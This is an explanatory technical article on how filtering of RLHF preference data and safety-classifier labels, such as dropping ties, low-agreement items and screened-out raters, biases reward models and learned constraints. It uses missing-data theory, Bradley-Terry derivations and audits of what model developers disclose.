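# Correcting for Undocumented Filtering in Safety Training and Preference Datasets

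## How feedback data is collected, filtered and used

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them in part on recorded judgements. Human or AI raters pick the better of two answers to the same question, or mark a message as harmful or harmless. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers the raters preferred and less likely to produce the kinds they marked harmful. Before training, someone removes part of the data, including ties, items on which raters disagreed, work by raters the developer distrusts, and material too disturbing to show anyone. Sometimes the developer records what was removed and how much, but often there is no such record.

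Filtering creates a missing-data problem. A model fitted to the surviving records reproduces the pattern in those records, but the developer wanted the pattern in the full set. Statisticians have studied missing data for fifty years, mostly in medicine and social surveys, and have good corrections for some kinds. For feedback data, the central question is whether the surviving records are enough to recover the judgements the developer set out to collect.

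### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is part of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on raw text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists three main post-training methods: instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; RLHF, which instils preferences that are hard to write down as rules; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

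Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two common painkillers are safe together, and the developer picks that question as a prompt. A language model writes several answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, suggests four to eight per prompt, from more than one model, because a choice between near-identical answers carries little information. Three raters then choose between answer A, which is short and cautious, and answer B, which is longer and more reassuring. They may also mark how strongly they prefer one answer, but training commonly uses only which answer they chose. An AI judge can replace the raters. Lambert estimates that an AI verdict costs less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human one.

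The handbook's filtering rule then discards any pair with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one vote is 67% agreement, so with three raters the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. The painkiller question stays in the dataset only if all three raters choose the same answer.

The surviving pairs train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt with an answer and returns one number. The standard recipe assumes that these numbers relate to people's choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

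P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the gap is r_A − r_B. A gap of zero gives an even split. A gap of 0.405 gives a 60% preference for A, since e^0.405 is 1.5 and 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so if 60 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40) = 0.405. Training fits these gaps by minimising −log P(winner preferred to loser), averaged over the retained pairs.

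Adding ten points to both rewards does not change the formula's result, so choices can identify only differences in reward, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They also note that often no more than one person judges a given pair. The network therefore cannot rely on vote counts for each pair and has to pool pairs that share features such as topic, length or tone. As a result, losing one kind of record can shift the scores of similar records.

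In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because optimising for the score without restraint tends to make the text worse. No human rates the answers at this stage, so whatever the reward model learned from the filtered data carries over to the language model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular and simpler alternative, drops the reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, so the filtering still affects the result.

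### Learned constraints

Developers also use labelled data to teach a model what it must not do. A learned constraint is a limit on behaviour inferred from examples: a refusal boundary, a cost model (which scores harm the way a reward model scores quality), or a safety classifier. To train a classifier, raters mark messages as harmful or harmless, and a network learns a score s for each message. The estimated probability that a rater would mark the message harmful is 1 / (1 + e^−s). The arithmetic is the same as before, so a score of 0.405 corresponds to 60%. The developer picks a threshold, perhaps 50%, and blocks every message above it.

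The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a working system of this type, trained on more than 1.19 million human-labeled and synthetic examples. Several language models voted on labels for examples that had none. The system adds a third category, "controversial", for messages whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. It can screen messages in a live chat or supply a reward signal for training another model, so a gap in its data can affect users through the screening or through the model it helps train.

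Raters disagree most about prompts near the boundary between harmful and harmless. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), raters used a four-point harm scale to label prompts that a strong existing classifier had got wrong. The researchers then merged the scale into two labels, but agreement still reached a kappa of only 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A filter on agreement removes such prompts first, although they are the ones that determine where the boundary lies.

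### Where records disappear

Some prompts are removed before anyone judges responses to them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset of comparisons, has no prompts with unsafe content or personal information because an earlier collection effort had excluded them. A model trained only on this dataset gets no direct evidence about how people would rank two answers to a dangerous request.

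Some projects also filter the raters. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on preferences between images, accepted only candidates who matched professional artists' annotations on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) removed raters who contradicted their own earlier ratings, gave nearly the same score every time or answered implausibly fast. It also removed individual hasty responses, and together these steps cut the dataset from 99,901 interactions to 87,836. A test against experts excludes careful people with unusual taste as well as careless ones, while a speed check mostly catches carelessness.

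Dataset builders remove some items because their annotators can't judge them. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) dropped 14 items about games and comics from its benchmark because none of its annotators understood them. The number is small, but all 14 came from the same online subculture.

Ties are a much larger loss. They made up 26.32% of the annotations in the data behind *ResponseRank* (2025), which ignored them in training and evaluation. A developer can also avoid ties by using a rating scale with no midpoint. Indifferent raters then have to pick a side, and the data doesn't record that they were indifferent.

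Filtering out samples with low agreement removes even more data. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 38% of its samples, 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific and 15% because raters reached no consensus. For a test set, *MER 2026* (2026) had three raters judge each of 1,000 comparisons, and only 380 produced a consensus. It then dropped ties, which removed one more sample. The consensus rule had already removed 620 comparisons and any ties among them, so this last figure does not show that ties were rare.

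Models increasingly do the filtering. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them, using reward models to check most of the pool for consistency. Pairs on which the existing reward model was confident enough were accepted without further checking, so the old model's outputs helped determine the new model's training data.

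Other material is left out for legal reasons or to protect raters. The ethics board for *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025) approved the work on condition that annotators saw no illegal material, such as images of child abuse, and the dataset contains none. Buyers also discard some of the human data they purchase. Lambert advises them to expect to throw out a larger share of a vendor's early batches than of later ones, while both sides are still settling the instructions.

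### What the data should have represented

The intended distribution is the population of prompts, responses and judgements that the developer meant the data to represent. The retained data is what remains after filtering, and the discards are what filtering removes. Defining the intended distribution for a given project takes more than statistics. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have some authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system behaves.

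Whether a filter does harm depends on whether raters are meant only to extend the designers' judgement or to represent the public. In the first case, a dissenter has misread what the designers want, and dropping the dissenting vote cleans the data. But if raters represent the public, dropping that vote removes information the data should contain. Coyne therefore considers measures of agreement inappropriate when the aim is to record a population's preferences or give it a say.

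Filtering can still be justified in that case. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the assumption that a rater always has a stable preference for the task to capture. A click made without reading the answers is not part of the distribution the dataset is meant to represent, so deleting it corrects the data. But most filters cannot distinguish random clicks from unpopular opinions.

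The retained fraction, f, is the share of collected records that a filter keeps. It is 0.38 for the comparisons in *MER 2026* and 0.65 for the pairs that Liu and colleagues gathered. The retention probability is the chance that the filter keeps a record with given features and a given label, and it can vary widely within one dataset. For example, if the filter keeps only unanimous pairs and three raters vote independently, a pair on which opinion divides 60 to 40 has a 28% chance of being kept (0.6³ + 0.4³), while a pair that divides 90 to 10 has a 73% chance.

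The retained fraction f does not determine the retention probabilities. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 comparisons favour A and that 640 survive filtering, so f is 0.64. If the filter kept 64% of the verdicts for A and 64% of those for B, A still wins 60% of the surviving comparisons. If it kept 80% of the verdicts for A and 40% of those for B, 480 of the 640 survivors favour A, or 75%.

A further condition, positivity, requires that every kind of record in the intended distribution had some chance of being kept. For preference data, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require that every combination of a prompt and two responses have some chance of reaching a rater. Since no dataset could cover all possible text, they relax this to combinations of underlying features. Illegal images fail the condition when the rules exclude all of them, and so do ties when the developer drops every one. Giving extra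 weight to the records that remain cannot make up for a kind of record that is missing entirely. Whether the condition holds can depend on what counts as a record. Under the unanimity rule, the 60-to-40 pair has a 28% chance of being kept, but a split vote on that pair has no chance.

### Why a record is missing

Before 1976, analysts commonly assumed that data went missing entirely by chance, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018). Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out the weakest general conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps. The current classification of missing data grew out of that paper, although Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, note that one of its three labels, "missing completely at random", does not appear there. Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing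 data*, distinguish the three classes by what the chance of a value being missing depends on.

Data is missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance that it is missing does not depend on any variable in the analysis. For example, if a disk fault deletes one comparison in ten regardless of content, the remaining comparisons are a smaller sample of the same population.

Data is, confusingly, called "missing at random" (MAR) when the chance of loss depends only on things that are still observed. For example, a company's lawyers might order half the verdicts on medical prompts deleted, without looking at which answers won, while the prompts stay on file. Medical verdicts would then be underrepresented, but the remaining ones would resemble the deleted ones, and the missing verdicts could be counted from the prompts on file.

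Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even given everything observed. This happens when a reviewer deletes verdicts that favor the reassuring painkiller answer because the reviewer suspects the rater was careless. It also happens when ties are dropped, because the verdict is the reason for the deletion.

*A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines data as missing at random (MAR) if the chance of any pattern of gaps, given the values observed under that pattern, does not depend on the values missing under it. If a filter deletes a whole record, including the prompt, none of its values remain observed. MAR then requires that the chance of deletion not depend on any of those values, which makes it the same as missing completely at random (MCAR). The two can differ only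 if someone kept the prompts or other features of the discarded records, and a release that contains only the retained pairs does not include them.

Carpenter and Smuk show that a correctly specified regression on the complete records alone is valid if the chance of a record being complete, given the predictors, does not depend on the outcome. A reward model is a regression of this form, with the texts as predictors and the verdict as outcome, so deleting records by topic is less likely to bias it than deleting them by verdict. However, an analyst cannot confirm from the data which kind of deletion took place. Carpenter and Smuk state that data alone can never definitively distinguish values missing at random (MAR) from values missing not at random (MNAR), because the evidence would be in the missing values.

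### What outsiders know about the filter

Anyone who wants to correct for a filter needs information about it from somewhere else, and how much there is varies widely.

When discarded data are lost, the best case is that the filtering rule is public. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes its rule in detail. It removes an item if even one rater marks both responses as invalid. Each remaining item has three to five verdicts, and the rule keeps the three that agree most, then removes the item if those three still differ by more than two points. Readers can work out from this which patterns of votes were always removed, but not how common they were.

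Sometimes only the total amount of filtering is known. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the vendor and researchers excluded about half of all annotations at various stages. That gives an f of roughly 0.5, but the retention probabilities can't be recovered from one total for several filters. The two filters that each kept 640 comparisons show how much filters can differ even when their totals match.

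In the worst case, only the size of the filtered dataset is known. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports 37,120 samples after the removal of annotations that "did not meet our criteria at various stages", but it does not give the starting size, so f cannot be calculated. Developers of commercial models usually disclose even less. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis which found that after 2022 the major developers virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how the annotators were trained. Open models are not much better documented. As of November 2026, Lambert knew of none whose developer had released its human preference data in full together with the methods used to collect it.

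## What developers report about the data they discard

Outsiders rarely see discarded feedback, so most of what they know about it comes from the papers and reports that developers publish with their models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews this documentation for three closed model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini) and three with publicly downloadable weights (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen). The documents date from March 2022 to August 2025.

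Chalkidis searched each family's documents for answers to the same ten questions. The first three cover which objectives the developer chose, who chose them, and which takes priority when two conflict. The next three cover how annotation worked, how the developer hired and prepared annotators, and where the prompts came from. The last four cover whether the developer filtered the preference data, how much it collected, how it used the data, and whether it published any.

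Each answer got a grade from 0 to 4, where 0 means no information, 1 means limited and very vague information, 2 means limited and mostly vague information, 3 means more or less complete information with a few unclear points, and 4 means complete information that meets open science standards. The filtering question covers criteria and practices but not amounts, so a developer could answer it completely without revealing the retained fraction f.

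### Filtering in six model families

| Family | Reported filtering of feedback in early versions | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Removal of duplicate prompts, over-long prompts and prompts with personal data | Nothing from GPT-4 onwards |
| Claude | Exclusion of ties and the weakest preferences | Nothing from Claude 2 onwards |
| Llama | Llama 2: manual review, apparently only of answers written for the model to imitate | Llama 3: removal of pairs with similar responses. Llama 4: classifiers that select "high-quality" prompts and responses |
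| Gemini | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gemma | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen | Nothing | Nothing |

Chalkidis calls data filtering "very under-specified" across these documents. None of the entries includes the amount of data removed, though the developers mostly documented how they used the data in training.

Even when a developer describes its filtering, it can be unclear which data was filtered. In its Llama 3 report, Meta describes removing responses with too many emojis or too much apologising, and pairs of low quality or low difficulty. Chalkidis could not determine whether these steps applied to the reward model's data or only to the examples that the language model imitated. The difference matters for learned constraints because chatbots often begin a refusal with an apology.

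The audit has its own weaknesses. One person did the reading and grading, and the relevant details are sometimes in the appendices of 100-page documents. OpenAI's table sorts prompts by who wrote them, and its contractors ranked the answers to all of them, but Chalkidis wonders how OpenAI collected preferences from its customers without training those customers. The audit also leaves out DeepSeek, Kimi and OLMo, a project known for its openness, so it probably understates what the most open developers disclose.

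### Two accounts from 2022

The most detailed descriptions of filtering come from the first papers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic paid online workers to chat with a language model. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful one or, in sessions designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The worker could also mark how strong the preference was. The researchers kept a comparison only if the worker had marked a preference stronger than the weakest option, and they kept no ties. They gave all remaining comparisons equal weight, regardless of preference strength.

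The rule is clear, but the paper's data section does not give the number of comparisons it excluded. The section gives the number that remained, about 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The same 118,000 would remain if workers had chosen the weakest option in 10% of the helpfulness comparisons and the rule had removed about 13,000, or if they had chosen it in 40% and the rule had removed about 79,000. Anthropic published about 160,000 of its comparisons, the only such release Chalkidis found among the six families, but the release consists of pairs of accepted and rejected replies, so readers cannot use it to count the excluded comparisons.

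Bai and colleagues also tested whether their reward models were calibrated, meaning that the gap between two scores correctly predicts how often workers prefer the higher-scoring reply. Models trained only on the helpfulness data were very well calibrated, but the test comparisons came from the same dataset and had passed through the same filter. The result shows that the models reproduce the retained data, but it doesn't show that they would be right about the close calls the filter removed. The researchers limit their claim of calibration to data that resembles the training set.

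Anthropic selected its workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by the quality of their labels. The researchers evaluated about 20 of the most prolific workers, who had supplied roughly 80% of the data, and kept working with those who did well, guessing that people who write well also judge well. When the researchers later compared labels, the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

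OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach to choosing raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers tested how often candidates agreed with them, both in flagging sensitive text and in ranking answers. They also graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts, and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, but used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and 6 out of 7 on the writing test. The appendix on screening does not give the number of candidates who failed.

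The two companies measured agreement on different tasks, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but many of the people whose judgements trained Anthropic's models might have failed OpenAI's test. Whether excluding them would have been a loss depends on what the raters were for. Coyne treats a test against the designers' own labels as a clear sign that raters are there to extend the designers' judgement. But Ouyang and colleagues also wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and agreement with a researcher's labels may be a poor test of that sensitivity. Coyne finds that developers often give only partial or implicit reasons for such choices, or none, which makes it hard to know whether a screening test removed mistakes or opinions.

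OpenAI has some evidence on the effects of its screening. It hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and used none of their work for training. Labellers in this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% in the screened group, so the screening did not create an unusually uniform group. These rates only measure agreement within each group, so the screening may still have changed which answers labellers preferred.

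More records were lost once labelling began. The researchers told labellers to skip prompts if the task was very unclear. Labellers marked 7.9% of the prompts that stayed in the reward model's training set as ambiguous, so the share among incoming prompts was probably higher. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI encouraged them to declare a tie when two answers were of similar quality. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI then dropped the tied pairs from training. Four answers make six pairs, so a tie between two answers leaves five pairs, and a tie among three leaves three.

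Readers cannot calculate the number of ties from the published figures. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts. That would make about 199,000 pairs before ties were removed if every prompt had four answers, and about 1.2 million if every prompt had nine. This range is wide enough to fit any plausible number of ties.

These losses are also easy to miss in the audit because Chalkidis discusses the screening under hiring and the ties under data use, while the entry on filtering covers only prompts and text length. Anyone trying to reconstruct a dataset's losses has to check every stage of collection, including those the developer does not call filtering.

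### After the early papers

Only the GPT, Claude and Llama families had high-quality documentation even at the start, and Chalkidis found that disclosure declined substantially or stopped in later versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 mentions additional comparison data but does not give its size. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not make clear whether or how training used human feedback.

Chalkidis does not reject commercial secrecy as an explanation but puts more weight on three others. Developers' reports now concentrate on reasoning, tool use and other new abilities. There may be little new to report about human feedback. Models also now generate most of the training data, so human judgements may matter less. The filtering problem remains despite this last change, because developers filter AI judgements too, as the builders of Skywork-Reward-V2 did.

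Missing documentation does not prove that a developer filtered anything. Google and Alibaba reported collecting human preferences for early Gemini, Gemma and Qwen models but reported nothing about filtering them, so they may have removed some or used them all. For GPT-5, OpenAI may also have used no new human preferences. Filtering is common in projects that describe their methods, so it would be surprising if a large company trained on every label it bought. But that is an inference from other projects' datasets, and it gives no estimate of how much any particular company removed.

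### Projects that count their losses

Academic projects often disclose more. *Omni-Reward* includes a benchmark for testing reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Its builders wrote criteria for comparing two responses, then judged which response was better by each criterion. Filtering removed 38% of the samples and left 3,725 pairs, which implies they started with about 6,000. About 4,600 samples had usable criteria, and the builders removed about 900 of those, nearly one in five, because of disagreement.

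With those numbers, a reader can calculate f and see how much each rule contributed. It is less clear how the same rules would work with other annotators, because three doctoral students in computer science did all the annotation and a more varied group might have disagreed more often. *Omni-Reward* argues that explicit criteria leave less room for cultural and individual differences than a broad question about helpfulness would.

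The 38% also describes only the test set. The project's main reward model learned from 317,000 other pairs, about 69,000 of them new. For the new pairs, GPT-4o wrote a preference and chose the response that satisfied it, and three smaller models checked the result. The description of this check does not include a rejection rate, so the filtering of the test set is better documented than the filtering of the training data.

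A single number is sometimes enough to measure a filter. In *ResponseRank*, 26.32% of annotations were ties, or about 10,400 verdicts across 9,846 comparisons with four annotations each. An earlier step had removed comparisons in which either text was longer than 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the share of ties might be different for longer answers.

*SP^2DPO* (2026), a variant of direct preference optimisation, accounts for every record it removed during cleaning. It started with 61,135 pairs, deleted 11 duplicates and 101 records with an empty field, and kept 61,023, for an f of 0.998. Language models then annotated each pair, and some attempts failed because of time limits, badly formatted output or the AI provider's content filter. Content-filter failures are worth counting separately because a filter is most likely to block disturbing material, so even a small total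 loss could remove much of the data on a dangerous topic.

*MAPES* (2026) gives the most informative account. It trains a model on four values (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions) using UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The researchers first kept only pairs that had complete ratings, were no longer than 6,000 tokens and had an overall score that favoured the chosen response, which left 43,080. They then assigned each pair to the value on which the chosen response had its biggest lead and discarded pairs where it led on none, which left 37,663. After setting aside 2,000 pairs for validation, they cut each value's group to the size of the smallest, 5,457 pairs, for a total of 21,828.

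The counts are separate for each value, so readers can calculate the chance that a pair was kept in the last step. Every truthfulness pair in the training portion was kept, because that group was the smallest, while helpfulness pairs had about a 41% chance. The first two steps depended instead on the ratings, and a pair whose chosen response led on none of the four values had no chance of being kept. The published counts start at 43,080, after the first step, but the code and source data are public, so anyone can calculate how many pairs the first step removed.

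A project can also describe its rules well without making their effect clear. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports written by AI, three annotators with PhDs ranked the reports for each task. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. When the annotators still disagreed, the researchers discarded the item, reasoning that each report might have its own strengths. Neither percentage is the number of items discarded. The researchers also excluded pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100, because those would have been too easy. The two rules remove some of the closest comparisons and some of the most obvious ones, and readers cannot tell from the retained benchmark alone how many of each are missing.

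### Records about the raters

Even a complete count of discards would not explain why raters judged as they did. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material could change what raters prefer. A strained rater might, for example, favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation over ones that suggest practical help. The supporting evidence comes mainly from content moderation, where workers have reported serious psychological strain, and nobody has yet shown the effect in preference ranking.

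To illustrate how large the problem could be, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suppose that raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing one kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that kind of answer then rises by 3 points. A pair that would otherwise split raters evenly splits them 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12. More data would not remove the shift, because the errors all favour the same kind of answer. Filtering for agreement would not remove it either if the raters work under the same conditions and make the same errors. The filter might even increase the share of those errors by removing the judgements of the few raters who were not under strain.

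Testing this would require records that outsiders seldom have. Preference datasets normally contain the prompts, responses and choices, and often the time of each choice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that rater identities are not reliably available. Records of what a rater saw earlier, time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing, and logs of which tasks went to whom are often missing too. Public sources rarely show whether the people who rank answers also label harmful content.

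The same records would help an outsider examine a filter on raters. With rater identities and timestamps, an analyst could check whether a person's choices changed over a long session, and whether the filter removed mostly late work or mostly the work of particular raters. Without them, the analyst can only look for changes across the whole dataset. If the developer has already removed hasty or inconsistent raters, this may also have removed some of the evidence of strain.

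## How filtering changes a reward model: derivations

Anyone who knows a filter's retention probabilities can calculate how it changes the recorded preferences. Take one pair of answers, A and B, and let p be the share of verdicts in the intended distribution that favour A. The filter keeps a verdict for A with probability q_A and a verdict for B with probability q_B. By Bayes' rule, A's share of the retained verdicts is

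P(A preferred, given kept) = p·q_A / (p·q_A + (1 − p)·q_B)

B's share has the same denominator, so the odds of A over B are p·q_A / ((1 − p)·q_B). Taking logarithms gives

log-odds among retained verdicts = true log-odds + ln(q_A / q_B)

In the earlier example, 60% of verdicts favoured A, and the filter kept 80% of the verdicts for A and 40% of those for B. The true log-odds are 0.405 and the shift is ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.693. Their sum, 1.099, corresponds to 75%, matching the earlier count. The shift depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a filter that kept 8% and 4% would leave far fewer records but produce the same 75%.

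Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive this shift for analysts who deliberately thin a dataset. For example, epidemiologists studying a rare disease may keep every patient but only a few healthy people, fit a model to the smaller sample, and subtract the shift. The formula also holds when the shift varies with the features of a record. *Local Uncertainty Sampling for Large-Scale Multi-Class Logistic Regression* (2016) extends it to more than two outcomes, where the log-odds between any two shift by the logarithm of the ratio of their retention probabilities.

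These analysts can subtract the shift because they chose the retention probabilities. An outsider with only the retained verdicts can measure the sum of the true log-odds and the shift, but not the two separately. If A wins 75% of the retained verdicts, the true share could be 75% with no filtering by verdict. It could also be 60% with verdicts for A twice as likely to be retained, 50% with a ratio of three to one, or 25% with a ratio of nine to one. More data from the same filter would only make the estimate of the sum more precise, so the outsider needs a limit from another source on how unequal the retention probabilities could be.

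The structure of a reward model does not solve this problem. The Bradley-Terry model requires gaps to add up, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, but the shifts a filter produces can add up too. Suppose a reviewer is more likely to keep a verdict when the longer answer won, and ln(q_A / q_B) is proportional to the difference in length. The retained verdicts then fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with a bonus for length added to every reward. We cannot tell from these verdicts whether the bonus comes from the filter or from a real preference for long answers. Other filters produce shifts that do not add up, and the model then fits badly, but it would also fit badly if the gaps in people's real preferences did not add up.

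### Filters on agreement

When several people label the same item, dataset builders have to combine their labels into one. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes the usual rules. Many projects take the majority label and discard items that have no majority, while others require a larger majority or a unanimous vote.

Suppose k raters judge a pair independently and each prefers A with probability p. All of them choose A with probability p^k, and all choose B with probability (1 − p)^k. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the odds of A over B among those pairs are (p / (1 − p))^k, so the log-odds are k times the true log-odds. This agrees with the general formula, because a rater's verdict survives only if the other k − 1 raters agree with it, which adds k − 1 times the true log-odds.

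With a 60% preference for A and three raters, 28% of pairs survive filtering, and A wins 77% of those (0.216 / 0.28). The best-fitting reward gap rises from 0.405 to 1.216. The table shows how several filtering rules affect the same 60% preference.

| Rule | Pairs kept | A's share of kept pairs | Log-odds relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, no filter | 100% | 60% | 1 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 64.8% | 1.5 |
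| Unanimous, three raters | 28% | 77.1% | 3 |
| At least four of five | 42.4% | 79.5% | 3.3 |
| Unanimous, five raters | 8.8% | 88.4% | 5 |

The four-of-five rule keeps more pairs than three-rater unanimity but exaggerates the preference more, so the retained fraction doesn't reliably indicate how much a filter distorts the labels. The factor by which the four-of-five rule multiplies the log-odds of a preference also varies from pair to pair, from about 3.3 when opinion is nearly even to almost 4 when nearly everyone agrees. Under unanimity among k raters, the factor is k for every pair, so the retained labels still follow a Bradley-Terry model, with every reward multiplied by k. A calibration test on comparisons that passed through the same filter would therefore not detect the distortion.

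Majority voting keeps every pair but discards the minority's votes, so it also exaggerates preferences. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this effect for a linear classifier. With m labelers per item, training on majority labels inflates the weights by a factor that grows as the square root of m. The weights keep the right proportions to one another, but the classifier becomes overconfident.

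The proof assumes that all labelers apply the same weights and differ only in how noisily they do so, and it restricts how the features are distributed. Under those conditions, training on all the separate labels gives correct probabilities if the model describes the labelers' noise correctly. If it doesn't, majority labels can be safer, because their errors keep shrinking as labelers are added. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues found that majority labels gave worse calibration and more classification errors than the full set of labels.

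The unanimity result also holds when disagreement reflects real differences in preference rather than noise. Suppose 70% of the population always prefers the cautious painkiller answer and 30% always prefers the reassuring one. Three raters drawn at random all choose the cautious answer with probability 0.343 and the reassuring one with probability 0.027. Keeping only unanimous labels therefore turns the 70/30 split into 93/7, although no rater made a mistake. Real feedback may be closer to this case than to pure noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and traced most disagreements to factors such as underspecified tasks or response style.

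The result requires independent votes, but raters who judge the same pair may share an office, a set of instructions or a reading of an unclear prompt. Suppose half the pairs go to each of two offices, and 80% of raters prefer A in the first office and 40% in the second. The overall preference for A is 60%. Three-rater unanimity keeps 40% of pairs, compared with 28% if votes were independent, and A wins 72% of the kept pairs instead of 77%. Measuring how far real raters depart from independence requires datasets that publish individual votes.

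### Ties

Dropping ties does not change the odds between verdicts for A and verdicts for B, because the developer keeps every verdict of both kinds. It can still distort what a reward model learns, depending on how ties arise. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares two classic models of ties. Both give each answer a strength λ, equal to e raised to the answer's reward, and include a parameter ν for how readily people declare a tie.

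In Davidson's model, from 1970, the probability that A wins is

λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν·√(λ_A·λ_B))

The probability that B wins has the same denominator, so the odds of A over B are λ_A / λ_B regardless of ν. A Bradley-Terry model fitted after removing ties therefore recovers the correct gap between A and B.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that people cannot perceive very small differences and declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. The probability that A wins is

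λ_A / (λ_A + ν·λ_B)

If A is twice as strong as B and ν is 2, A wins with probability 2/(2 + 2) = 50%, B wins with probability 1/(1 + 4) = 20%, and the other 30% are ties. Dropping the ties raises the odds that A wins from 2 to 2.5, so the fitted gap is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 instead of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With this value of ν, dropping ties increases small gaps by about a third and large gaps by a nearly constant amount, close to ln 2.

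An analyst cannot tell which model is right from the verdicts on a single pair, even with the ties included, because Davidson's model also produces a 50/20/30 split, with a strength ratio of 2.5. As the gap in strength widens, ties become rare faster under Rao and Kupper's model, so an analyst with verdicts on many pairs could compare the two. That comparison requires the ties, so a developer who deletes them loses the evidence about whether the deletion was harmless.

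A developer can instead stop raters from declaring ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) analyses this case with Rao and Kupper's model, assuming that raters who would have declared a tie choose at random. In the example above, half of the 30% goes to each answer, so the split becomes 65 to 35, the odds fall to 1.86, and the fitted gap shrinks from 0.69 to 0.62. The paper proves that the gap always shrinks under these assumptions, by at most ln((1 + ν²) / 2ν), which is 0.22 when ν is 2. With the same raters and answers, forcing a choice therefore understates the gap, while dropping ties overstates it.

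In a simulation with a known reward function, they found that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model estimated reward gaps less accurately than a model with ties. The average difference in error was small, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.035 as the tie parameter rose from 2 to 10. They then applied a correction for shrinkage to Anthropic's published comparisons. With the correction, a very small language model ranked between 56% and 60% of test pairs correctly, depending on the assumed value of ν, up from 53%. For a larger model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's answers in 56% and 54% of the cases where they picked a winner.

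These gains do not show that the correction recovered the true gaps. Bai and colleagues had removed ties and the weakest preferences from that data, so the comparisons had not come from raters forced to choose at random. Under Rao and Kupper's model, such a dataset would need a correction in the opposite direction. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so a model can be accurate while misjudging every gap. Liu, Ge and Zhu had two AI models search the comparisons for remaining ties. One labelled 847 pairs as tied and the other 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on which model judges them.

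Chen and colleagues more directly tested the effect of dropping ties in machine translation. They generated 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They then used direct preference optimisation to train one model on clear pairs alone and another on both clear and tied pairs. On new clear pairs, the average reward gap was 8.2 for the model trained on clear pairs alone and 2.4 for the model trained on both.

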